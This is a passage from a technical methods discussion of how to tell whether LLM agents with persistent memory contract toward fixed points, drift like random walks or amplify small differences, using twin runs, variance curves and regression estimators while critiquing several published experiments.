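A positive index can occur without exponential separation, although Shimao and colleagues treat it as a sign of such separation, while adding that it is no formal proof of chaos. We can test their reading by calculating the index for loops whose behaviour we know. In a random walk, distance grows as the square root of time t, so the logarithm of distance is half the logarithm of t plus a constant. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of distance over rounds 3 to 20 has a slope of about 0.051, which is close to two of the four values in the table even though a random walk has no exponential growth.

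The same calculation works for the other regimes. In each case, the runs start together and follow the straight-line rule:

| What separates the runs | g | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise in each round | 0.9 | 0.017 |
| Fresh noise in each round | 0.95 | 0.030 |
| Fresh noise in each round | 1 | 0.051 |
| Fresh noise in each round | 1.05 | 0.080 |
| Fresh noise in each round | 1.1 | 0.114 |
| A different constant push in each run | 0.9 | 0.059 |
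| A different constant push in each run | 1 | 0.102 |

The index is positive even under contraction, because runs that start together must first spread out to their final distance from each other. Shimao and colleagues' lowest reported value, 0.0221, would fit contraction with g between 0.9 and 0.95. Their highest, 0.0947, would fit either mild amplification or runs that each pick a direction early and keep moving at a roughly constant speed.

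The rows with constant pushes matter for the experiment without chance because its agents reread the altered scenario in every round. The wording therefore influenced every round, not only the start. Two wordings could give the committee different fixed points. Preferences under the two wordings would then move apart for many rounds even if the loop were contracting, just as a pinned note keeps twin agents apart.

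Removing chance doesn't exclude a random walk either. Once two transcripts differ, the model continues each one differently, and these differences can affect the two committees much as independent noise would. The finding that harmless rewording can change a committee's decision still stands, but it remains unclear whether the differences grew exponentially.

### What would show amplification

The shape of the curve distinguishes amplification from random drift better than its average slope does. An exponential with a slope of 0.051 multiplies the distance by 1.29 between rounds 5 and 10, and by 1.67 between rounds 10 and 20. A square-root curve, which random drift would produce, multiplies it by 1.41 both times. On a logarithmic plot, the exponential is straight and the square-root curve flattens. Amplification also flattens near the ends of the measurement scale, so the comparison has to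 stop before that happens.

Changing the size of the initial gap gives a stronger test. Suppose the planted entries create gaps of 0.5, 1 and 2 after the first write. Ten rewrites later, the average gaps should be about 0.05, 0.11 and 0.21 if g = 0.8, or 1.3, 2.6 and 5.2 if g = 1.1. In a random walk, they should still be 0.5, 1 and 2. We need to average the signed gaps because noise pushes pairs apart in either direction, which increases the average distance but does not change the average signed gap. Shimao and colleagues used wordings that can't be ranked from less to more, so their design could not include this test.

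The test is more precise when both runs share the same chance events. Schreiber's *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* explains that in physical systems, even a tiny amount of noise makes nearby runs drift apart as in a random walk, which hides how the system itself changes differences. One remedy is to expose two copies to exactly the same noise. In the linear model, a single pair then shows whether the gap shrinks, stays the same or grows.

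An experimenter can give two language-model agents the same chance events in a similar way. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a log-probability. The sampler adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each one and picks the token with the highest total. Each token is as likely to be picked as in ordinary sampling. To give the twin the same chance events, the experimenter saves the random numbers and reuses them. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) uses this method to regenerate a text after a change to the input, and *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) uses it to compare different models.

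These random numbers are tied to positions in the text, so one extra word in a twin's notes shifts everything after it, and the twins no longer use the same random numbers for matching words. Restarting the sequence of random numbers at each task and each rewrite limits this mismatch, but many commercial services don't give users that control. *Jacobian-Causal Memory Control for Persistent Memory in Language Model Systems* (2026) estimates the effect of a memory by averaging differences between paired runs. When the random numbers can't be controlled, it uses independent runs instead, with wider uncertainty intervals.

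Giving two runs the same random draws shows whether the loop shrinks or amplifies differences between their starting memories, but not how similar copies will be in use. Loreto, Paladin and colleagues point out in *Characterization of chaos in random maps* that a system can contract under shared noise, meaning that its runs converge, while runs with separate noise end up far apart. If the loop contracted under shared noise, the starting notes of two deployed assistants would stop mattering, but the assistants could still disagree on any given day because their random draws would differ.

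### Why text loops separate in jumps

All these predictions assume that gaps change gradually, but in text loops a difference often stays invisible for a while and then appears all at once.

Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, studied how small differences grow within a single answer. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model the same prompt many times, each time with a tiny change to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model. The model always chose its most probable next token, so chance played no part. In about 90% of the pairs of runs they compared, both runs began with the same words, and the distance between their internal states sometimes shrank. Once one token differed, the model read it back as part of its own text, and the runs separated quickly. An exponential curve fitted the distances poorly, so Jaca and colleagues also measured sensitivity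 by the number of tokens before the first difference.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, used a five-agent committee like the earlier ones. After confirming that they could replay each selected call exactly, they slightly perturbed the model's internal state while it was choosing a single token. They compared low-margin tokens, where the runner-up was close behind the winner, with high-margin tokens, where it was far behind. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 low-margin trials (11.8%) and in none of the 2,560 high-margin trials.

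The direction of the push also mattered. Pushes that narrowed the margin changed the text in 43% of trials, while equally large pushes that widened it changed the text in 2.5%. This is consistent with a small difference having an effect only when it tips a close choice.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai followed 15 of the low-margin changes in wording to the end of the committee's discussion. The text remained different in all 15, but the committee's preferences or final decision changed in only four, including three where the decision changed. They selected these cases because the text had already changed, so the figures don't show how often small differences matter in general. They also didn't compare the committee with a single agent, so the experiment can't show that discussion amplifies differences.

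An agent with a notebook has several such thresholds. A planted sentence may leave every payment decision the same for ten days. Then, on the eleventh, one twin holds a borderline payment and the other releases it, and their notes record different events from then on. Finding no gap after a few rewrites is therefore weak evidence of contraction. Borderline cases also make the most sensitive value probes. If the base agent holds a payment about half the time, a slight change in its notes can shift that rate visibly, while the rate for a payment it always holds probably won't change.

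An experimenter who looks only at averages can also mistake sudden jumps for gradual growth. Suppose each pair of runs stays together until a single jump, with a 5% chance of jumping in each round, and then stays a constant distance apart. No gap grows gradually, but the average distance rises smoothly, and the index of Shimao and colleagues comes to 0.079. A mean gap of 0.5 could also come from twenty pairs each 0.5 apart, or from eighteen identical pairs and two that are 5 apart. The experimenter should plot every pair and report how many have separated by each rewrite.

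Some differences disappear before they reach a threshold. Jaca and colleagues limited how far back their model could read. With windows of intermediate size, the paired runs wrote identical words until the altered prompt had moved out of view. Both runs then had the same text in view, so they never separated. With larger windows, the prompt stayed in view and the runs eventually diverged. For twin agents with the same random draws, the equivalent is a planted sentence that drops out of the notes before it has changed a decision or any other note. The perturbation is then gone for good, unless an archive or log keeps a copy that the agent can read later.

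## How does the spread between identical runs grow?

Replicate runs provide the noise floor for a twin experiment. They can also serve as a separate test, without the experimenter planting a difference, because the way their spread grows depends on the loop gain. This test needs many runs, because a variance is much harder to estimate than an average.

### Estimating the variance at each rewrite

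After rewrite t, the experimenter probes the saved memory of each of the R runs, averages the scores to get v̄(t), and calculates the sample variance:

S²(t) = sum over all runs of (v(t) − v̄(t))², divided by R − 1.

Subtracting the average across runs at each rewrite removes any steady trend that the runs share. Probe noise adds e² divided by the number of readings per memory to every point on the curve, so this amount must also be subtracted.

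If the scores are roughly normal, the relative standard error of S² is about √(2/(R − 1)). That is 100% for 3 runs, 47% for 10, 32% for 20 and 10% for about 200. The 95% interval for the true variance is also lopsided, going from 0.58 to 2.1 times the estimate with 20 runs and from 0.27 to 39 times with 3. Probing the same three runs more often doesn't help much, because it reduces only the probe noise. A smooth curve doesn't show that the estimates are accurate either, because every point comes from the same few runs, and one run that diverges from the others early can raise the rest of the curve.

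### Levelling off, straight line or exponential

The three regimes are easiest to compare on a plot of the logarithm of the variance against the logarithm of t. There, a contracting loop that has levelled off has a slope of 0, and the straight line of a random walk has a slope of 1. Here is what the straight-line rule predicts between rewrites 5 and 20:

| What separates the runs | Variance at 20 ÷ variance at 5 | Log-log slope |
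|---|---|---|
| Noise, g = 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.08 |
| Noise, g = 0.95 | 2.2 | 0.56 |
| Noise, g = 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Noise, g = 1.05 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| Noise, g = 1.1 | 28 | 2.4 |
| A different constant push in each run, g = 1 | 16 | 2 |

An amplifying loop grows exponentially, so its slope on this plot keeps rising. At g = 1.1, the slope is 1.8 between rewrites 5 and 10 and about 3 between rewrites 10 and 20. Runs that each move at their own constant speed keep a slope of 2 throughout, so a slope that keeps rising is better evidence of amplification than a high one.

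The same plot works for squared displacement, (v(t) − v(1))², averaged over the runs. This measure excludes the jump at the first write. However, a trend shared by all the runs would push the slope toward 2, so the experimenter should subtract the average change across runs before squaring.

Intermediate slopes are normal in real data. *Approaches to Macroevolution*, a review of how species change over geological time, places most fossil lineages between a random walk and no net change, but closer to no net change. Probe noise can also create an intermediate slope. With s = 0.2 and a single reading per memory (e = 0.3), a random walk has a slope of about 0.64 between rewrites 1 and 20 if nobody subtracts the noise.

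Twenty runs are enough to tell a random walk from g = 0.8 or g = 1.1. In a random walk with 20 runs, the measured ratio of the two variances falls between about 1.8 and 9 in 95% of experiments, which excludes the ratios for g = 0.8 (1.1) and g = 1.1 (28). With 3 runs, the range is 0.13 to about 120, which includes every ratio in the table. Telling g = 0.95 from a random walk with these two variances alone would take roughly 70 runs.

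### Comparing short and long steps

The variance between runs uses only where each run is at a given rewrite. The steps within each run hold information too. In a random walk, the change over five rewrites has five times the variance of the change over one, and Lo and MacKinlay (1988), in *Stock Market Prices Do Not Follow Random Walks*, built a test on this fact. Their variance ratio for steps of length q is

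VR(q) = variance of v(t+q) − v(t), divided by q times the variance of v(t+1) − v(t).

A random walk has a ratio of 1, with or without a steady trend. A contracting loop that has settled around its fixed point has a ratio of (1 − g^q)/(q(1 − g)), which is 0.67 for g = 0.8 and q = 5. The ratio is below 1 because steps away from the fixed point tend to reverse. A ratio above 1 means that steps tend to continue in the same direction. For q = 2, the ratio minus 1 is approximately the correlation between consecutive steps.

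Lo and MacKinlay applied the test to 1,216 weeks of US stock returns from 1962 to 1985. In an index that weighted all stocks equally, the correlation between one week's return and the next was 0.30, which corresponds to a ratio of about 1.3, and they rejected the random walk. They noted that this result did not support mean reversion, the economists' name for contraction, which would give a ratio below 1. They also developed a version of the test that allows the size of the steps to vary over time, which suits an assistant whose page changes more after a busy day than after a quiet one.

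A single run of an agent is usually too short for the test. With N steps, the standard error of the ratio at q = 5 is about √(4.8/N), or 0.49 for one run of twenty rewrites, so a true ratio of 0.67 would be hard to tell from 1. Pooling twenty such runs reduces the error to 0.11, although short runs also bias the ratio. How well the test detects contraction also depends on q. *The Size and Power of the Variance Ratio Test in Finite Samples* (Lo and MacKinlay, 1988) reports simulations in which the test, with a suitable q, detects a contracting series as well as two other standard tests do. The experimenter should fix q before looking at the data.

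Probe noise distorts the variance ratio more than the variance curve, because the noise is large relative to one step but small relative to the spread built up over many steps. For a random walk with s = 0.2 and e = 0.3, VR(5) is 0.35 instead of 1, which looks like very strong contraction. Averaging nine readings per memory raises it only to 0.73. Subtracting twice the remaining error variance from both variances before dividing corrects the ratio.

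### Borrowing models from the fossil record

Palaeontologists have a similar problem when they measure, say, the teeth of a mammal through successive layers of rock and want to know whether the species was evolving in a direction, wandering or staying put. They argued about this in words for a long time. Hunt (2006), in *Fitting and comparing models of phyletic evolution*, replaced the argument with a calculation. Each model predicts a mean M and a variance V for the change between two samples. If the actual change is Δ, its log-likelihood is

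log L = −½ log(2πV) − (Δ − M)²/(2V).

Adding this up over all the changes shows how well a model fits. A model with more adjustable numbers always has an advantage, so Hunt compares models by the Akaike information criterion, which is twice the number of adjustable parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. The lowest value wins. For an agent whose score is now v, the predictions for the change over the next k rewrites are:

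| Model | Mean change, M | Variance, V |
|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0 | k s² |
| Random walk with a steady trend c | k c | k s² |
| Stasis: independent scatter around θ | θ − v | a constant |
| Contraction or amplification around θ | (g^k − 1)(v − θ) | s²(1 − g^(2k))/(1 − g²) |

Hunt's *Evolutionary Patterns in Fossil Lineages*, a set of lecture slides, compares the models in the first three rows across 251 series from 53 lineages. It classifies 5% of the series as directional, 49% as random walks and 46% as stasis. Stasis here means g = 0, where each value is independent of the last. An agent whose new page depends partly on its previous one fits neither stasis nor a random walk, so the last row is essential. The contracting version of that row is one of the five standard models that *Cope's Rule in a modular organism* fits to body size in fossil colonial animals.

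*evoTS*, a software package for such series, adds a random walk whose steps become exponentially more variable over time. This would make the variance grow exponentially without any amplification, for example if an assistant's tasks became more eventful every week. With replicates alone, this growth could easily be mistaken for amplification. Twin runs would distinguish the two, because a planted gap stays constant on average when the steps only get bigger but grows when the loop amplifies it.

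Ergon (2026), in *A Critical Look at Directional Random Walk Modeling of Sparse Fossil Data*, found that with realistic measurement errors the estimated variance of the steps is often negative. Analysts then have to set it to zero, which turns the random walk model into a fixed trend plus sampling error. This is much less of a problem with agents, because experimenters can probe saved memories again and rerun the whole lineage from the start.

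### Where the spread has to stop

The ends of the scale flatten the variance curve sooner when the steps are larger. On a scale from 0 to 10, a random walk that starts at 5 with s = 0.2 has a standard deviation of 2 after 100 rewrites, so the ends have hardly affected it by then. With s = 1, the standard deviation reaches 2 after four rewrites, and the curve is nearly flat by the twentieth. It helps to plot the number of runs near either end of the scale alongside the variance, and to end the fit when more than a few runs are that close.

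Distances between embeddings also have a limit, but it is less obvious. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so their cosine distance (one minus the cosine) is close to 1. Even unrelated texts are closer together than that, because they share a language, a style and often a format. The experimenter therefore has to measure the distance between unrelated texts, using the same embedding model and the same amount of text as for the replicates. If the replicates level off at that distance, the flat curve is not evidence of contraction.

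*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives one such reference. In nearly 104,000 utterances from conversations between language models, the average distance was 0.41 for pairs on the same topic and 0.68 for pairs on different topics.

### A thousand rounds of conversation

Those utterances come from an unusually long replicate experiment. In each run, three copies of one model talked to each other for 1,000 rounds with no topic, task or reward. Before speaking, each copy received a fixed prompt, its name, the latest messages, and older passages the software retrieved from an archive of its past interactions. The archive grows but nobody rewrites it, so the setup is related to a memory-writing agent but isn't strictly one. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Phi-4 had three runs each, 15 in all.

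Kong and colleagues turned every ten rounds of text into one embedding vector. They measured within-run diversity as the cosine distance between that vector and the run's first one, and cross-run diversity as the average cosine distance between runs of the same model at the same point. For unit-length vectors, cosine distance (one minus the cosine) is half the squared Euclidean distance, so cross-run diversity equals the sample variance between runs, summed over all 3,072 dimensions of the embedding.

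Over the last 500 rounds, the average distance from the first ten rounds was 0.192 (95% interval 0.165 to 0.220). By then it was rising by only 0.0011 per 100 rounds, a rate indistinguishable from zero. Cross-run diversity stayed low and broadly stable after some early changes. The vocabulary kept growing, but ten-round blocks covered the equivalent of 2.4 topics each in the first 100 rounds and 1.6 in the last 100, as measured by a topic model that used only word counts. Kong and colleagues call this combination of new words and narrowing meaning semantic collapse.

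Averaging over more text brings vectors closer together, so the 0.192 for ten-round blocks, which contain several thousand words each, isn't directly comparable with the 0.68 for utterances on different topics. A fairer comparison used equal 200-token windows of model conversations and Reddit threads on the same six questions. The average distance from the first window was 0.37 for models and 0.51 for people, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.192 and 0.68.

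The temperature results show that low variance between runs can be misleading. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied Phi-4's vocabulary by about 36 and GPT-4-mini's by about 21. Cross-run diversity fell from 0.45 to 0.02 for Phi-4 and from 0.27 to 0.04 for GPT-4-mini, and within-run diversity fell too. But at temperature 2 the models often wrote fragments of code, stray names and several languages in one sentence. An embedding model probably places scrambled texts close together, so the diversity scores may have fallen only because the text was incoherent. The conversations generally moved further from their starting points at moderate temperatures than at either extreme.

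Temperature was one of 13 interventions. The others were:

- longer outputs, different prompts and a decoding rule that avoided recent content
- switching off the long-term memory, or retrieving more varied memories
- mixing models, changing the number of agents and using other simulation software
- models with fewer safety restrictions, and a model with its tendency to agree turned down
- training for diversity, and unrelated passages inserted every 30 rounds

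None of them reliably produced broader conversations that still made sense. Training for diversity raised cross-run diversity by 0.26, but each run had degenerated into repeating its own nonsense. The training also seemed to raise within-run diversity by 0.40, but most of that increase was a jump at the start. When Kong and colleagues measured from the second ten rounds instead of the first, the increase was 0.09 and no longer significant.

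When Kong and colleagues switched off the agents' long-term memory, GPT-4-mini's cross-run diversity fell by 0.18, from about 0.28. This suggests that long-term memory had been preserving differences between runs rather than pulling the runs together. However, the agents still had their recent messages, and the researchers tested only this one model, with three runs per condition.

The same study also included a single agent that read only its own output and archive, the closest setup to an agent with a notebook. Its distance from the start rose early and then slowed, as in the groups, so the levelling off doesn't depend on conversation between agents. Cross-run diversity was lower than in groups of three by 0.28 for Phi-4 and 0.12 for GPT-5.6 Luna. It was higher by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

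We can estimate how far to trust differences between sets of three runs from a test by Kong and colleagues. They ran six shorter runs per model and recalculated cross-run diversity while leaving out one run at a time. The average standard error was 0.066 with three runs, 0.046 with four and 0.033 with six. Relative to the distances, these errors are much smaller than the 100% error for a single score, probably because an embedding averages over many dimensions. A difference between two sets of three runs would still have a standard error of about 0.09 on average. For GPT-4-mini it would be about 0.065, so the drop without memory is nearly three standard errors.

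### Contraction, or just a shared start and prompt?

Low cross-run diversity is not enough to show contraction. Each model's runs started the same way and read the same prompt in every round, which told each copy that it was in an infinite space without rules and could do anything it wanted. Runs that start together and take small steps stay close under any regime. A prompt that produces much the same conversation each time would also keep the runs alike, even if the archive had no influence.

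How the spread changes over time is more informative than how large it is. In a random walk, cross-run variance would double between rounds 500 and 1,000, and nothing like that seems to have happened. But each model's runs didn't all converge either. Kong and colleagues sorted each model's ten-round blocks into clusters and found that a block's cluster depended more on which run it came from than on how late it occurred, and that some clusters contained blocks from only one run.

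A loop that contracted to a single fixed point would have lost such differences. The runs may have settled in separate basins, or they may not have been true replicates. Each run gave its agents new names, which stayed in the prompt throughout and could have had a small, constant influence. Kong and colleagues use the names to explain why runs differed even at temperature zero.

A control could settle this by using the same prompt and names but very different starting memories, such as an archive about tax law in some runs and one about seabirds in others. If the distance between these runs falls to the distance between runs that started alike, the loop contracts. If it stays large, the original runs were close mainly because they began close.

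If the runs converge, a test that takes less compute can show how much of their similarity comes from the prompt. The experimenter gives the model the same prompt many times with an empty memory and measures how similar the opening conversations are to each other. If they are as similar as the late rounds of separate long runs, the prompt alone can explain the similarity.

Kong and colleagues came closest to such a control when they inserted unrelated passages every 30 rounds. The conversations moved away and then returned. But the software added the passages only to the prompt and never wrote them directly into the archive, so the conversations may have returned simply because the passages were gone.

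### Agents left without a task

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) tested agents that wrote their own memory, with three replicate runs of ten cycles for each of six models. Each agent could store, search and delete entries in a persistent database, and its last message in each cycle became a private note to itself for the next. The prompt told the agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted.

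Szeider found three patterns in the 18 runs. Some agents gave themselves projects. One, running o3, invented a variant of an ant-colony search algorithm, wrote code for it and looked for bugs. Others experimented on themselves. For example, a Gemini agent predicted its own next action and got it wrong. The rest wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Philosophy |
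|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Three runs per model are enough to show that the models differ. If we shuffled the 18 labels at random, three or more models would end up with three matching runs only about 1% of the time. (The labels come from reading the transcripts, so it would help to have a second reader who didn't know which model wrote what.)

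Szeider describes the behaviour of GPT-5, o3 and Opus as deterministic, but three runs can't show that a model always does the same thing. A model that built projects in half of its runs would still build them in all three runs of one experiment in eight. Three out of three is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as low as 37%. Szeider also used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, which probably made the runs more alike than they would be in ordinary use. Even so, Grok produced all three patterns at temperature zero.

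The labels also can't show how the spread grew, because each run has only one label. Agents that built projects or wrote philosophy started doing so immediately, so much of the spread may have been there after the first cycle. Grok's three outcomes could have come from small differences that the loop amplified, or from a chance choice at the start that the notes then preserved.

A human operator answered whenever an agent sent a message, which added another source of variation. In one Opus run, the operator mentioned being mortal, and the agent began writing notes about the meaning of finite things. To get a variance curve from this design, an experimenter would have to script the operator's replies, score every cycle (for example, by how much of the text is about the agent itself) and run one model at least twenty times.

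## How do you find a fixed point, and when is it an artefact?

To find a fixed point, the experimenter needs some runs that start above it and some that start below it. Runs that all begin with the same memory can't show where other memories would lead. In Kong and colleagues' conversations, for example, each model's runs stayed close together, but they had started from the same point. Even with runs from both sides, a short or noisy record can make a fixed point appear where there is none.

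### Starting from both sides

For the company's assistant, the experimenter could write five versions of the page, ranging from notes that nearly always favour waiting to notes that nearly always favour acting, and run each version ten times with the same tasks. This is a spread-start design. Suppose the five versions score 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 after the first write. Twenty rewrites later, the average scores should be:

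| Start | Contraction toward 6 (g = 0.8) | Random walk | Steady trend of 0.05 (g = 1) | Amplification away from 5 (g = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 5 | 6 | 5 (runs split between both ends) |
| 7 | 6.0 | 7 | 8 | 10 |
| 9 | 6.0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |

A steady upward trend also lifts the runs that start at 1, but it can't pull down the runs that start at 9.

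The design is sensitive because the starts are far apart. If we regress final scores on starting scores, a random walk gives a slope of 1. The standard error is about 0.045 for these fifty runs at s = 0.2. At g = 0.99 the slope would be 0.82, four standard errors lower. Probe noise has little effect because the starting scores have a variance of 8, so an error variance of 0.09 flattens the slope by only about 1%.

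If the model's first write turns all five pages into similar prose that scores about 6, no differences remain to track, and the experiment shows only that the first write removes them. One remedy is to start from pages that the same model wrote under different instructions, since it may change its own prose less.

### A fixed point from a straight line

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, turned this idea into an estimator. They fit a line through the starting and final scores of many runs:

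final score = I + s × starting score.

(Here s is the slope, not the noise.) A second stretch of the same length should apply the same line again, so the fixed point is the score that the line leaves unchanged, I/(1 − s). They call this score the attractor's position, and 1 − s its strength. A strength of 1 means that the starting score has no influence on the final score, and a strength of 0 means that differences between starting scores remain unchanged.

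Suppose the assistant's runs start at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and average 4.5, 5.1, 5.7, 6.3 and 6.9 after twenty rewrites. The slope is 0.3 and the intercept is 4.2, so the strength is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and the fixed point is 4.2/0.7 = 6. After another twenty rewrites, the runs that started at 1 should average 4.2 + 0.3 × 4.5 = 5.55.

The position agrees with the formula c/(1 − g), but the strength depends on the length of the runs. Under the straight-line rule, s is g raised to the power of the number of rewrites, so in this example g is the twentieth root of 0.3, or 0.94. The same loop would have a strength of 0.26 after five rewrites and 0.95 after fifty, so experimenters who want to compare studies of different lengths should convert strength to g first.

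### Fifty rounds of the telephone game

Perez and colleagues tested chains of text, not memory-writing agents. In each chain, a model received a text and an instruction, and its output went to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction, 50 times in a row. The instruction was to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. They tested six models on 20 human-written starting texts, with five random seeds per text, for a total of 100 chains for each model and instruction. Software scored every version for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

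The fitted slope was between −1 and 1 in every combination, so all of them had a fixed point by the paper's definition. Attraction was stronger under freer instructions. It was 0.22 to 0.42 higher (95% interval) for "continue" than for "rephrase", with "take inspiration" in between. One chain started from an angry message to a man who had belittled the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 rounds of "continue" with GPT-3.5, the text had become a tribute to a dead friend, whereas after 50 rounds of "rephrase" it was still an angry farewell.

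To check that freedom was the cause, Perez and colleagues used a single task and varied the size of the change they asked Llama-3-8B to make, from "very minor" to "radical". Attraction strengthened with the size of the permitted change for every property except length. If this carries over to notes, an agent told to rewrite its page freely would lose the influence of its original page sooner than one told to correct only errors.

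The first round was a poor guide to later rounds. In the "take inspiration" task, Mistral-7B's texts looked less toxic than Llama-3-8B's after the first round, but by the ninth, Llama-3-8B's were much less toxic.

Toxicity had the strongest attraction of the four properties, and its scores quickly gathered near zero. But zero is the bottom of the scale, so no chain could approach it from below. A steady downward push that stops at the floor would produce the same pattern. The estimate also depends heavily on five social media comments, which Perez and colleagues chose to cover the range of toxicity. The other 15 texts were scientific abstracts and news articles. (Llama-3-8B gave similar results with 100 starting texts.)

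From these numbers, one unchanging straight line also seems too simple. Under such a rule, any strength below 0.9 after 50 rounds implies a g above 0.95, which means very slow contraction. Texts may instead settle quickly, each near its own level, and then stop changing. An experimenter can tell these apart by calculating the slope after 5, 10, 20 and 50 rounds. The slope falls by the same factor every round if contraction is slow, but falls early and then levels off if texts settle quickly.

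Perez and colleagues also start the regression from the human text, so part of the attraction may come from the first round. But they show that the scores often kept changing after that round, especially in the freer tasks.

### When one line hides two end states

For both Llama-3 models, the final positivity scores formed two separate peaks, which a straight line can't represent. Suppose four groups of chains start at −0.8, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, and the two negative groups end at −0.5 and the two positive ones at 0.5. The fitted slope is 0.75 and the intercept is 0, so the estimate is a weak attractor at 0. But no chain ends near 0, which is the border between two basins.

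The result is more misleading if chance decides which peak a chain reaches. If half the chains from every starting point end at −0.5 and half at 0.5, the slope is 0 and the estimator gives an attractor of maximum strength at 0. Perez and colleagues found a lower positivity attractor for Llama-3-8B than for four of the other five models. Its texts may have been generally less cheerful, or more of its chains may have ended in the lower peak.

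Plotting every run's final score against its start is a better first step than fitting anything. If the final scores form two peaks and the share of runs in each peak depends on the start, that suggests two basins of attraction. If the shares are the same from every start, the starting memory no longer matters, even though individual runs still end far apart.

### A fixed point from a single run

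Because a spread-start experiment takes many runs, researchers sometimes try to estimate the fixed point from the fluctuations in a single run instead. Dongre and colleagues did this by regressing the change in divergence on its current level in their eight-turn conversations. If the fitted line is a + b × current divergence, the predicted change is zero at −a/b, which is their estimate of the equilibrium.

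Reminders of the goal lowered this estimate from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but raised it from 14.8 to 15.7 for LLaMA-3.1-70B, although the paper describes their effect as a consistent downward shift.

Each of the six lines fitted by Dongre and colleagues evidently rests on seven changes, because the rank correlations they report are all multiples of 1/28, as they would be for seven points without ties. The changes may come from one conversation or be averages over several. Averaging would reduce the noise but would not make the series longer.

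With so few points, the method will almost always find an equilibrium. A least-squares line always passes through the average of its points, so the estimated equilibrium, −a/b, equals the average divergence over the first seven turns plus a correction of (last reading − first reading)/(7 × |b|). For LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders, the correction is a tenth of the total change, so the estimate of 20.4 is close to the average reading. A random walk with the same fitted slope would also give an estimate close to its average reading.

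Reminders may still work. Dongre and colleagues also simulated customers in shop and airline conversations, where reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% in three models. That comparison of averages doesn't depend on there being a fixed point. A judge model rated the replies as better aligned with the customer's goal when reminders were used.

### Why a random walk seems to pull back

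Regressing changes on levels gives a negative slope even when nothing pulls the run back. The regression fits a constant, so it effectively compares each reading with the run's own average. If one reading is well above that average, others must be below it, and some of those come later. High readings are therefore followed by falls more often than the true rule would produce.

The statistician Maurice Kendall derived an approximation for the resulting error in g. With T changes in the series, the estimate is off by about −(1 + 3g)/T on average:

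| Changes in the series | Average estimate when g = 0.8 | Average estimate when g = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.31 | 0.43 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

A random walk over twenty rewrites thus looks, on average, like contraction at g = 0.8. (The approximation is too mild at g = 1, where the real error is somewhat larger.)

The usual significance tests also fail here, because under a random walk the estimated slope doesn't follow the textbook distribution. Dickey and Fuller (1981), in *Likelihood Ratio Statistics for Autoregressive Time Series with a Unit Root*, worked out the distribution for a test of whether the constant is 0 and g is 1, including critical values for small samples. With 25 observations, the related test of the slope alone requires a t-value below about −3.0 instead of the usual −1.7, and the threshold is lower still with fewer observations.

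We can apply this to Dongre and colleagues' results, because we can calculate each line's t-value from the share of variance it explains and the number of points, which is seven. The six t-values run from −1.4 to −3.6, and only LLaMA-3.1-8B without reminders gets below −3.0. Seven points are too few to tell whether the other five series are random walks. Dongre and colleagues take the consistently negative slopes as robust evidence of a restoring force, but a random walk would usually produce them too.

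Probe noise makes the slope even more negative, because an error that raises one reading lowers the next change by the same amount. Over seven changes, a random walk with s = 0.2 and a probe error of 0.3 gives an average slope of roughly −0.9, while pure scatter around a constant level gives about −1.14. Four of Dongre and colleagues' six slopes lie between −0.96 and −1.25, so scatter could explain most of what they found. Their observation that divergence did not keep growing over eight turns still holds, but the slopes add little to it.

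### How to avoid a false fixed point

Longer runs reduce Kendall's bias but not the effect of probe noise. To reduce that effect, the experimenter can take two independent readings of each memory, use one as the level and calculate the change from the other. A chance error in the level then doesn't carry over into the change. The remaining error makes the slope too shallow but doesn't create a false restoring force.

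If we fit a separate constant to each of a hundred short runs and average the slopes, the estimate is very precise but has the same bias as a single run. Replicates share their instructions and tasks, so we can usually fit one constant to all of them, and the bias then shrinks as we add runs. In a spread-start design, regressing final scores on starting scores avoids this bias, because the experimenter sets the starting scores and later chance events can't affect them.

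Another useful check is to run the same analysis on a thousand simulated random walks with the same length, number of runs, step size and probe noise as the real data. If the real slope falls well within the range of simulated slopes, it is not evidence of contraction.

A further check is whether a fixed point predicts runs that played no part in estimating it. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three copies of a model rank possible diseases for a set of symptoms, read one another's answers and revise them over five rounds. They fitted a rule in which each copy moves partly toward its neighbour's answer and partly toward a fixed belief of its own, the anchor. They ran each case three times, so they could fit the rule to two runs and test it on the third:

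| Model | Variance explained, same runs | Variance explained, new run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.61 | −0.94 |

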